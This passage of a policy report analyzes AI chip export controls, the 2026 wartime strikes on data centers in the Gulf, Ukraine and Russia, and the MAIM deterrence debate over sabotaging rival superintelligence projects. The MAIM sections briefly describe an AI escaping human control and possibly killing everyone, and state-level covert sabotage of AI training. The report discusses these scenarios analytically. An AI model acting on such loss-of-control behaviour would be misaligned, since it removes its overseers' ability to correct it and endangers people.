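China's reasons for wanting Taiwan also have little to do with chips. The Communist government has claimed the island since 1949, 38 years before TSMC was founded. A 2005 Chinese law calls for force if Taiwan secedes or peaceful unification becomes impossible. At the November 2026 summit, days after the new controls, Beijing still treated Taiwan as a question of sovereignty, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* argues that Xi would rather wear Taiwan down with military pressure and interference with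 shipping than fight a great-power war.

Chips could still affect when China acts against Taiwan. Defense Priorities reasons that if losing them would deter China at all, it will probably wait until it can make its own. The controls push China to reach that point sooner.

### Could the controls make war less likely?

Supporters of the controls argue that a Chinese military with worse chips is less able to take Taiwan. A US congressional commission reports that China's military wants advanced Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons. But a military needs far fewer chips than a company training the largest models, so smuggling could meet much of the military's demand.

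In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Pottinger (2023), who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, considers tighter restrictions on chipmaking tools and software to keep China dependent on imported chips. He acknowledges that this could be costly for the United States. Such a policy might preserve the silicon shield, since an attack on Taiwan could cut off China's supply. The United States came close to this policy in 2026, when it licensed H200s while still restricting equipment. But it works only if China accepts the chips, and its government kept hundreds of thousands of them out.

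A larger American lead might also make the race less dangerous. American companies would have room to slow down and test their systems, and China might decide that it could not win. But companies with a lead may try to extend it instead. ICLE says the case for controls depends on whether AI will transform the world within two or three years or only after a decade or more, by which time China may have caught up in chips.

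Short timelines strengthen the case for controls but also make them more dangerous. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was two years from superintelligence and that the controls would keep China from matching it, they would face a large, fast and visible loss of power, the conditions under which state A attacks. If AI progress is slow, they can wait and build their own chips instead of attacking.

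So far they have had good reason to wait, because the controls have slowed China's AI without stopping it. Pham and Scholten put China's share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 15%, against 74% for the United States, though the Federal Reserve calls the data uncertain. Chinese companies still produce some of the leading open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

The United States and its allies imposed similar controls on the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, withholding militarily useful technology through a body called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies, and that the list of controlled goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. The superpowers never fought each other, over the controls or anything else, mainly because they feared nuclear war. But the leaks probably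 helped, because a country has less need to fight for technology it can smuggle, rent or copy.

An attempt to stop China's AI completely would have to close off those alternatives. If the United States cut off all of China's advanced computing, or demanded that it shut down its largest data centers, Chinese leaders would be in a position much closer to that of Japan's leaders in 1941, and China has nuclear weapons. Their response to four years of leaky controls is a poor guide to what they would do then.

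## Wartime strikes on data centers in 2026

In 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centers with drones and missiles. All three countries were already at war, and many of the buildings they hit were used more for banking apps, websites and phone networks than for AI.

### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

On March 1, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes started fires and cut the power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did more damage. People across the region lost access to banking, payment and food-delivery apps. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone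 strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

Amazon divides its cloud in each region into zones so that if one fails, the others can take over. As Abuwasel (2026) points out in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, the drones defeated the usual backup arrangements by disabling two of the three UAE zones at once. Iran damaged the Bahrain sites again in March and April, according to the digital rights group SMEX. On September 15, Amazon said it had permanently lost the data stored in one UAE zone and in all of Bahrain. It was still trying to recover data from the other two UAE zones, according to *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, an explainer from the exiled Russian news site Meduza. Most customers had copies elsewhere and could carry on.

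Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the attack and said the sites supported American military and intelligence networks. Amazon sells cloud services to the Pentagon, but there is no public evidence that any military used these buildings. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, suggests that Iran's broader aims were to hurt America's Gulf allies, use up their air defenses and make its enemies afraid of it again.

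Iran then threatened other companies, listing sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and others as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", The Intercept (2026) reported. It also threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus planned for OpenAI and its partners, originally on ten square miles. That project is now reportedly under review, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

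SMEX cites reports that American and Israeli forces also struck at least two data centers in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

### Kyiv, then Yandex

According to RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»* ("Mournful Data"), a Russian missile destroyed a backup government data center in Kyiv in February 2022, but systematic attacks on commercial data centers began only in September 2026. On September 23, strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households. An attack also destroyed the building that housed the web-hosting company MiroHost's servers. Stokel-Walker, in Scientific American, dates the building's destruction to September 23, while The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* dates it to the following night.

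An attack on MiroHost affected only about one in 20 of its customers, because the company had reserved computing power in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Others were less prepared. Russia hit the provider Cosmonova's data center on September 25 and then hit it again, putting it out of operation. Two television channels suspended broadcasting, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*.

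Russia's Defense Ministry said that Ukrainian data centers "process and transmit intelligence data" for the armed forces. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that the ministry posted a picture of a drone the next day with the caption "Digital detox". Ukraine struck back and decided to protect its remaining sites better. It was already moving some equipment underground.

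The main target was Yandex, which runs Russia's best-known search engine and taxi app and develops YandexGPT, one of the country's leading AI models. Ukrainian drones hit its data centers at Sasovo on October 8, in Kaluga on October 9 and near Vladimir on October 11. The Sasovo and Vladimir data centers shut down completely, and the Kaluga one lost part of its equipment. Yandex had regularly practiced losing one of its six large data centers, but it had not practiced losing three within four days.

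Russians could not order taxis, check their email or pay for things. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that one user complained of having no money for food because all of it was on Yandex. The outages also affected services that people with diabetes use to track their blood sugar, and Yandex customers in Central Asia, Armenia and Serbia. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* reports that by November, Yandex had recovered 97.16% of the affected customer data and given up on the rest.

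Ukraine also hit a data center in the Saratov region belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and the developer of a rival AI model, GigaChat. A senior company representative said the attack did not affect operations, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*. The Council on Foreign Relations says a Sberbank site hit that week was still under construction. This was probably the same site, which would explain why operations were unaffected. But LB.ua reports that GigaChat had problems. LB.ua also counts six strikes in October on the 12 large data centers of Yandex, Sberbank and the internet company VK, while TechRadar counts about five.

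### Retaliation, disruption or slowing AI

Ukraine said it was retaliating, which explains the timing of the strikes but not the choice of target. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) places them in a wider campaign against Russia's economy, in which Ukraine had already attacked refineries, ports and online retailers' warehouses. Politico, as summarized by UA.News, says Ukraine wanted to disrupt military planning and communications. Both explanations could be true, since Yandex rents computing power to thousands of organizations.

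Ukraine did not list slowing Russian AI among its reasons for the strikes, and its choice of targets doesn't show whether that was a hidden motive. Two of the three Yandex sites it hit housed the company's three supercomputers, which Yandex uses to train AI models. The third site, Kaluga, hit on October 9, had none. The two sites with supercomputers were also among Yandex's largest buildings, so an attacker who wanted only to disrupt taxis and payments would have chosen them too.

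Russia's motive is easier to judge because the Kyiv buildings mostly served internet providers, web hosts and phone companies. Destroying them could disrupt daily life and perhaps military communications, but would hardly slow any AI research. Strikes on the Amazon sites in the Gulf would also do little to slow it, because those sites ran ordinary cloud services. Stargate UAE is the only clear case of a country at war threatening a site meant for advanced AI, and Iran had reason to threaten it as an expensive American investment within range of its drones. If the UAE shrinks the project, Iran will have slowed some AI construction without intending to.

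None of these wars began as an attempt to stop AI. Russia invaded Ukraine more than four years before it attacked commercial data centers, and Iran struck Amazon's data centers only after the United States and Israel had killed its supreme leader. The strikes are not evidence that a government would start a war over a data center. They also can't show how a country at peace would respond to losing one, because Russia, Ukraine and Iran were already using most of the force they were willing to use.

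The strikes do show how attacks on data centers can widen a war. Armies rent computing power across borders, and *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warns that a country might feel compelled to hit data centers in neutral states to deprive its enemy of that power. Iran's attacks on the UAE and Bahrain, which included the data center strikes, brought it into armed conflict with two more countries.

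### The damage to Russian AI

Computing specialists interviewed by the Russian science outlet T-invariant gave the highest estimate of the damage. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), fire and smoke probably seriously damaged all three supercomputers. The cooling systems use outside air, so soot may have reached the electronics. Cleaning them could take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years.

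Nobody outside Yandex can check whether the strike on Sasovo damaged the two supercomputers there, and the company declined to say, according to NDTV's *Drone Strike Hits Major Data Centre Owned By Leading Russian AI Company*. Yandex's quick recovery of customer data proves little about the supercomputers, because the company could have restored the data from a copy in another building even if the chips had burned.

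Judging by other figures, the loss appears serious but limited. The sites hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data center capacity, and full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Russian AI companies were already short of chips and electricity. Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi* ("Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers") puts Russia's total capacity at 1.8 gigawatts, compared with 50.4 in the United States and 30.9 in China.

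Russia was also behind in AI before the strikes, though estimates of the gap differ. Sberbank says Russian developers trail the Americans and Chinese by six to nine months, while a Kremlin-aligned university cited by the Council on Foreign Relations says the gap is as much as three to five years. Sberbank sells a Russian model, so it has an interest in the smaller figure. On either estimate, Russia was far enough behind that the strikes barely affect the worldwide race.

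If the supercomputers are ruined, Western sanctions will matter as much as the drone strikes in keeping them out of use. The damaged machines use Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020 that companies in most countries could replace with something better, but sanctions force Russian companies to buy chips through third countries at several times the price. A strike on a country that can buy chips freely or make its own would cause a much shorter delay, unless the attacker kept striking.

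Some Ukrainians and their supporters also claimed that the strikes had halved Russian bot traffic on social media. But the internet company Cloudflare found that the bots had merely moved to other hosts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*.

### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of war allows attacks only on military objectives. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data center becomes a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and damaging it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. These rules bind every state, including those like Iran, Israel and the United States that never joined the treaty that sets them out.

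A data center passes the first test only if the building itself serves the armed forces or is about to. One that processes intelligence or runs military AI passes, while one that stores park rangers' personnel files does not. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon therefore does not make every Amazon building a target. It is also not enough that engineers once trained a military model in a building if the army now runs that model somewhere else. An attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Iranian state television said the Guards had struck "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but the law required them to establish that role before attacking.

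Even a lawful target is illegal to attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Lawyers disagree about how to apply this to a building that serves both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes the whole building a target, so damage to the civilian servers inside doesn't count as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross says it does. Both sides count foreseeable injuries and deaths from a loss of medical services, but not the annoyance of being unable to reach a bank account. For example, an attacker would have to count foreseeable harm to people with diabetes who lose their glucose monitoring.

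Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. Just Security is right that outsiders know too little for a verdict, but Iran's own explanation weakens its case. On the Yandex strikes, UA.News quotes Joseph Jarnacki of RUSI, who says they probably broke the law. It also quotes the legal scholar Kubo Mačák, who says hosting bots or propaganda would not make a data center a lawful target. LB.ua says that Russian data centers coordinate military supplies and process intelligence. If Ukraine knew these three buildings were used this way, it had a much better case.

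These rules apply only once an armed conflict exists. The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force in the first place. A data center training a dangerous model with no planned military use would be a civilian object, even if neighboring states had good reason to fear the model.

### Cheap to hit and hard to protect

A Shahed drone costs tens of thousands of dollars by most estimates, and a large AI data center costs billions. It is too big to hide and can't be moved when a government threatens it. The industry's security standards mostly deal with intruders, fires and power cuts. Even a drone that misses the servers can disable them by hitting the generators or cooling equipment, or by starting a fire.

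Operators can put screens around exposed machinery and install radar to spot approaching drones, Stokel-Walker reports. Stopping drones is harder, because aviation law generally forbids companies from jamming them or shooting them down without official permission, and some newer models give off no radio control signals to jam. Building data centers underground would help, but in Russia it would cost about 40% more, according to Notizie.it.

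Spreading the work over several sites is usually a better defense, although MiroHost had to roughly double its computing capacity to do it. This suits AI training poorly, because while a web host can keep a spare copy of its customers' sites in Poland, a company that has spent billions of dollars on chips for one training cluster is unlikely to buy a second set and leave it idle. It can save copies of the model elsewhere, so in an attack it would lose computing power and time but not all of its training progress.

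Doug Madory, an internet analyst quoted by Stokel-Walker, says 2026 will be the first year in which drone strikes that destroy data centers become commonplace. Governments considering such a strike now know that it can work and that others have done it. Distance offers data centers only partial protection. The United States and China have room to build them far from any front line, and a Shahed drone launched from Iran can't reach Texas. But in June 2025, Ukrainian agents smuggled drones deep into Russia in trucks and used them to destroy bombers thousands of kilometers from the front.

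## Threats to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project

Some strategists expect countries at peace to threaten each other's data centers to slow a rival's AI. The idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. The countries that struck data centers in 2026 were already at war, and none of them said it was trying to slow an enemy's AI.

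### From fear to stalemate

The argument starts from the premise that a country could speed up all its weapons research at once if it alone had superintelligence. It might then overpower others without touching their nuclear arsenals, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a whole country's infrastructure. Or it might find a way to counter those arsenals, by tracking every missile submarine or shooting down every missile. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this second outcome a strategic monopoly.

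The lead could grow quickly through what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Suppose a company built an AI researcher that worked 100 times as fast as a person, and ran 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, the company would do a decade of research in a year. A rival six months behind would then be behind by what used to be five years of research.

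The paper also argues that a recursion at full speed would probably end with people losing control of the AI. A rival therefore has to fear both that the builder will keep control and be able to dominate everyone else, and that it will lose control of an AI that may then kill everyone. Israel did not face the second danger from an Iraqi bomb, because a bomb cannot act on its own.

The paper arranges a frightened government's possible responses as a ladder. On the lowest rung, the government spies on the rival's AI companies. On the next, it secretly interferes with an AI's training to delay or weaken the result. The rungs above that are open cyberattacks on a data center or its power supply, then physical attacks on the same targets. The top rung is broader hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI. According to the paper, missiles would probably be unnecessary.

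Defending a project would be slow and expensive. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the rival could still recruit insiders, hack the company or attack during construction. A government that understands this would expect to lose its project before finishing it, so it would not start. The paper predicts a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, and says this requires no treaty as long as both sides recognize their situation.

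The paper is partly a warning to Americans who want a new Manhattan Project for AI, modeled on the crash program that built the first atomic bomb. It describes such a project in a desert compound, easy to spot by satellite and staffed partly by Chinese citizens, and predicts extreme escalation as the typical result. The case for racing also assumes that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments know this. If they do, the rival has a strong reason to attack before it loses.

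*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends several measures to keep the stalemate from turning into a war. Governments should make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of something larger. They should improve their cyber tools so they don't have to resort to missiles. They should build large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and agree not to fortify them, because even a rumor of fortification could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a data center that runs chatbots. AI systems might one day carry out these inspections without revealing secrets, by reporting only whether a site follows the rules. The paper also mentions joint off-switches and calls for tight control of chips to keep terrorists and reckless governments out of the standoff.

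Under some of these measures, a country would leave its most valuable buildings easy to destroy. The superpowers accepted something similar in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting defenses against each other's missiles. But each had enough warheads to retaliate if the other cheated.

### A threat to act first

Under MAIM, a government that waits too long loses, whereas under MAD, a government that sees something alarming on the other side can wait, because it will still be able to retaliate later.

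| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems about to give a rival dominance |
| When it comes | After the attack | Before the rival has its advantage |
| What the offender loses | Its cities | Its AI project |
| If nobody acts | Nobody is harmed | One side may get superintelligence alone |

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, lists seven conditions that make mutual assured destruction (MAD) stable. A nuclear attack crosses an unmistakable line, can be seen in time to respond, and can be traced to the attacker. The victim's weapons will survive, and its counterattack will almost certainly succeed. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney find that AI clearly fails four of these conditions (the line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding)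 and may fail the other three.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this criticism judges a preventive threat by the standards of a retaliatory one. A saboteur does not need weapons that survive a first strike, and its sabotage can deter even if nobody finds out who did it. This fairly answers the objections about survival and attribution, but it does not resolve the unclear line or the poor visibility, which matter more to a government that has to act first.

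The same essay compares MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption" of Iran's nuclear program. That comparison looked better in September 2025, before the much larger war of 2026. The nuclear program was only one reason for that war, but repeated preventive attacks did not keep the conflict limited.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made an early and influential critique of MAIM. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates it, arguing that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. He argues that the Cold War never became open war because neither side could get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes a policy. He warns that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

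The RAND researchers also doubted that the threat would deter anyone. They argued that a country loses its project whether it gives in or is stopped by force, so refusing leaves it little worse off. But a country that refuses may also lose billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centers it could otherwise have kept for ordinary work. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a defiant country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research and slow its project.

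### Would China attack, and would the United States back down?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) think tank, reduces the argument to three claims, each of which assumes the previous ones. He assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur, though he thinks Russia might have more reason to attack because it can't compete in AI.

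| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | About 70% |
| China will then attack American AI and delay it by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

The argument is supposed to show that the United States will not build superintelligence alone, and that the two countries should develop AI slowly together, each under threat from the other, because this is the safest route available.

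The first claim depends on whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power. James Fearon considers what artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of work, could do in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that even with AGI, no country could reliably destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or stop every missile. The attacker could not rehearse such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If he is right, even a country with a far larger economy and better conventional weapons could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

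Chinese leaders might still fear it. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that governments act on what they believe about a technology, even if they are wrong. But Beijing has shown little sign of this fear so far. Mazarr says that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which wide use of AI matters as much as having the best model. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence at all. A government that expected to lose everything to American AI within a few years would probably not have held up so many Nvidia chips in Hong Kong. Delaney arrives at 70% because he expects China's awareness to grow as AI improves.

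China might also expect to stay close behind the United States. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that it is about six months behind and think it could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments under their essay that theft is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap. If so, theft is the form of sabotage least likely to start a war, because the victim still has its model.

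The commitment problem supports the second claim, that China would attack. China would have little reason to trust an American promise to leave it alone once nobody could enforce that promise. Delaney considers a remedy in which the United States trains its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any successor that lacks this rule. He doubts the United States would accept such a limit. China would also have to inspect the AI closely enough to trust that it had the rule, and American companies would be reluctant to allow that.

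Fear of retaliation counts against the second claim. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American nuclear policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague threats can deter, citing similar American warnings and the fact that no rival has taken down the US power grid. But if vague American threats protect the power grid, they probably protect the largest data centers too. China would be more likely to interfere secretly, as governments already do to each other, than to do anything that unmistakably crippled the American AI industry. It is doubtful that secret interference would delay superintelligence by six months.

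On the third claim, Delaney expects American voters to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. He also thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would agree to slow its own AI, which would make it easier for America to concede. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, or refuse to look weak. An actual attack on American soil might also harden opinion, as Pearl Harbor did in 1941. His 60% estimate is more convincing for a threat, or for sabotage that the government can keep quiet, than for a missile strike on Texas.

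Delaney multiplies the three estimates to get about a 25% chance that MAIM works as predicted. The same figures imply a 17% chance (70% × 60% × 40%) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Some of those cases would fall short of war, for instance if American companies rebuilt underground. Still, on these figures the dangerous outcome is two-thirds as likely as the one MAIM's supporters hope for. The estimates are one researcher's judgment, and multiplying them treats the claims as largely independent, though Delaney admits that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back.

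He does not endorse or reject the recommendation. He thinks whether it is right depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely people are to work out how to control AI without extra time, and how much worse the future would be if China shared power over it. Someone who thinks superintelligence will almost certainly escape control may accept some risk of war to delay it. Supporters of MAIM have a reason to leave AI companies open to foreign spies, so that rivals can see what is going on, while supporters of an American race would want the strictest security.

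### What a saboteur would have to see

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the two countries would struggle to see each other's progress, and he describes four problems. Spies can count chips and data centers, but progress also depends on ideas, which satellite photographs can't show. A breakthrough could come faster than an intelligence agency can report it. The work is spread over a dozen or more companies, many with several sites. Spying also causes trouble, because an agent who can judge how advanced a rival's AI is can usually steal it too.

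His main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model developed for much less money than comparable American ones. That was an intelligence failure, but DeepSeek had roughly caught up with the leading American companies, not overtaken them. The surprise was therefore less alarming than one from the leader would have been, and it is weak evidence that a country could leap to superintelligence unnoticed.

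Arnold's account of the consequences of poor information is more persuasive. If the United States saw China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and took it for a superintelligence project, it might attack needlessly. If it missed a real project, it might lose everything. Since the second mistake seems worse, a nervous government will lean toward attacking. Its rival can work this out and may decide to attack first. The same reasoning leads De Garis's Terrans and Cosmists to arm against each other.

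Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that two secretive governments would fear each other anyway. But a policy of attacking suspicious projects makes mistakes more dangerous, because a government that overestimates its rival might bomb a data center instead of wasting money on more of its own. Their better argument is that the threat of sabotage gives both sides a reason to accept inspections, since a country can help protect its data centers by proving they are harmless.

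### How much time sabotage buys

An AI project can survive an attack that destroys its data center. Wildeford and Delaney note that a company could rebuild the data center, move the training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Sabotage is much less useful after an AI exists than before, because a finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy to another country, which Iraq could not do with a reactor.

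Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the most advanced AI needs enormous data centers, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that the supply of the best chips is easy to disrupt. These claims are compatible, because an attack on only one or two sites might be enough to stop a single training run, even if stopping a country's whole program would take a war.

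The evidence so far suggests that sabotage would cause short delays unless it were repeated. Stuxnet probably delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The strikes on Yandex may have a longer effect because of the sanctions on Russia, but the United States and China are both better able to recover.

A short delay may not be worth the risk of war. In the two-state example, A gets about 50 a year while the odds of winning a war are even, and about 10 a year once B has its decisive weapon, so each year of delay is worth about 40 to A. Suppose the sabotage might start a war that would leave A 400 worse off than accepting B's dominance. Delaying B by a year is then worthwhile only if the chance of war is below about 9%. If the sabotage delays B by only six months, or has only an even chance of delaying B by a year, the chance of war must be below about 5%.

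Sabotage is worth more to A if the two sides use the delay to negotiate an agreement. If inspectors can then make sure that B never finishes the weapon, A keeps its 50 a year for good. Sabotage can therefore be worth a risk that would be too high if it only delayed B.

Sabotage also has a deadline because, in Mazarr's account of the RAND critique, a country that already has superintelligence could stop the attack altogether. A rival that is unsure how much time is left would have to strike early, when the evidence is weakest.

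### Where to draw the line

Nobody can say exactly how much progress would justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem, because a country can advance in steps too small for any one to seem worth a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes the intelligence recursion as a line, but that line is also unclear. AI systems already help with AI research, and a company could hand over a little more of the work each month, with no clear point at which people stopped being in charge.

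David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, which would be too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja, who report his objection, say that most projections estimate it would take months or years. A few months can be enough time to respond when the evidence is as good as Israel's photographs of the Syrian reactor, but a photograph of rows of computers would not show what they were being used for.

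Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a line need not be precise, because laws rely on words such as "reasonable" and still influence how people behave. But courts decide what was reasonable, and no court could settle such a question between the United States and China. Delaney makes a better comparison with NATO, which has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a member shot it down. Russia is probably more careful as a result.

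Both essays suggest that small attacks could themselves show the other side what the attacker won't tolerate. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also favors sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault, because it causes less diplomatic damage. A government will find it hard to hide its sabotage and also use it as a warning, because a company that blames a failed training run on a fault will fix the fault and try again.

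### Making data centers harder to attack

Some of the critics would rather discourage attacks on AI projects. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to do this. A country can protect its projects so that an attack would fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or give the rival a reason to prefer peace, for example by sharing the technology. He adds that punishment works badly against secret attacks because the victim may not know whom to punish.

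Mazarr combines protection with reassurance in a plan he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. Each would keep watching the other and investing to avoid falling far behind. The United States would also disperse, conceal and harden its data centers, and prepare the rest of society for AI-enabled attacks by anyone. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

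Mazarr's plan suits the future he expects, in which AI improves through many small steps and unevenly across fields. No country would then suddenly find itself helpless, and a promise not to attack would be easy to keep. If progress came in one large jump, a frightened government would break the promise.

Hardening data centers also takes years, and a rival might attack before the work is finished, as Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 before it could rebuild its air defenses. A suspicious rival would think that a country burying and hiding its data centers was preparing to race. Starting while nobody believes superintelligence is close would be much less risky than starting in the middle of a crisis.

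### Estimates of the danger of war

The most direct study of the question is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). It assumes that rapid progress toward AGI continues and examines how that would affect relations between states. After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. There are no past cases of AGI to count, so their conclusion is a reasoned judgment about how governments behave.

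RAND researchers also found that a country would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another country from gaining one. MAIM assumes the opposite, that the country behind will attack the leader. The RAND finding fits the nuclear record better. Israel was protecting a lead when it bombed Iraq and Syria, as was the United States when it considered bombing China. The leading country usually has stronger forces and less to fear from retaliation. If the finding is right, the period just after one country builds AGI would be as dangerous as the months before. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the finding to preventive attacks instead of preventive war, which is a useful change because an attack can stop well short of war.

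For the risk to be highest, leaders would have to believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, according to the study quoted in Import AI, a newsletter on AI research. The danger grows if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever builds it first. The newsletter concludes that experts who convince governments that AI will be immensely powerful may also make an attack more likely. This is not a reason to keep governments ignorant, because a government that learned the same thing suddenly, in a crisis, would have less time to think.

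Researchers disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to superintelligence, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues that speed makes companies and countries neglect safety, and that a state that thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel it must strike first. Kreps's case depends on openness, which a race for military advantage discourages. Even if she is right about the long period of uncertainty, a faster race would make the shift in power more abrupt, which is what drives state A to attack.

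Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games between rivals. When he adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that does not do what people intend, he finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. But governments would have to take these dangers seriously, and a leader who thinks only the other side would lose control has little reason to slow down.

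RAND also runs crisis exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants meet with a simulated national security advisor to discuss how the United States should handle an emergency caused by advanced AI. Such exercises help officials find options and gaps in their plans. They can't show how likely a war is, because the organizers choose the emergency and the participants' decisions can't start a real war.

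### Is AI a more tempting target than a reactor?

The RAND study lists four factors that affect how likely a preventive attack is: the expected shift in power, whether force would work, the likely downsides of using it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. These factors also help compare AI with the nuclear programs that states have attacked.

Superintelligence could shift power more than a country's first atomic bomb, which mostly protects its owner from invasion. It might let its owner dominate everyone else. It might also escape control, so even a friendly country's project could be a threat. But this shift is much less certain. Physicists knew that a bomb would work years before most countries could build one, while experts still disagree about what superintelligence could do to a nuclear power. The United States knew very well what a Chinese bomb could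 do, and still decided in 1964 that it could live with one.

Force would be easier to use against an AI project than against a nuclear program, but less likely to succeed. A large AI data center is easier to find than a secret enrichment plant, and an attack on it would release no radiation. A saboteur might also do damage without killing anyone or admitting responsibility. But Iraq and Syria each had one reactor that mattered, while the United States and China have many large data centers and companies that can share the work between them. An attack on commercial data centers might even speed up the project by prompting the government to start a military AI program, much as Iraq responded to the raid on Osirak with a secret weapons program.

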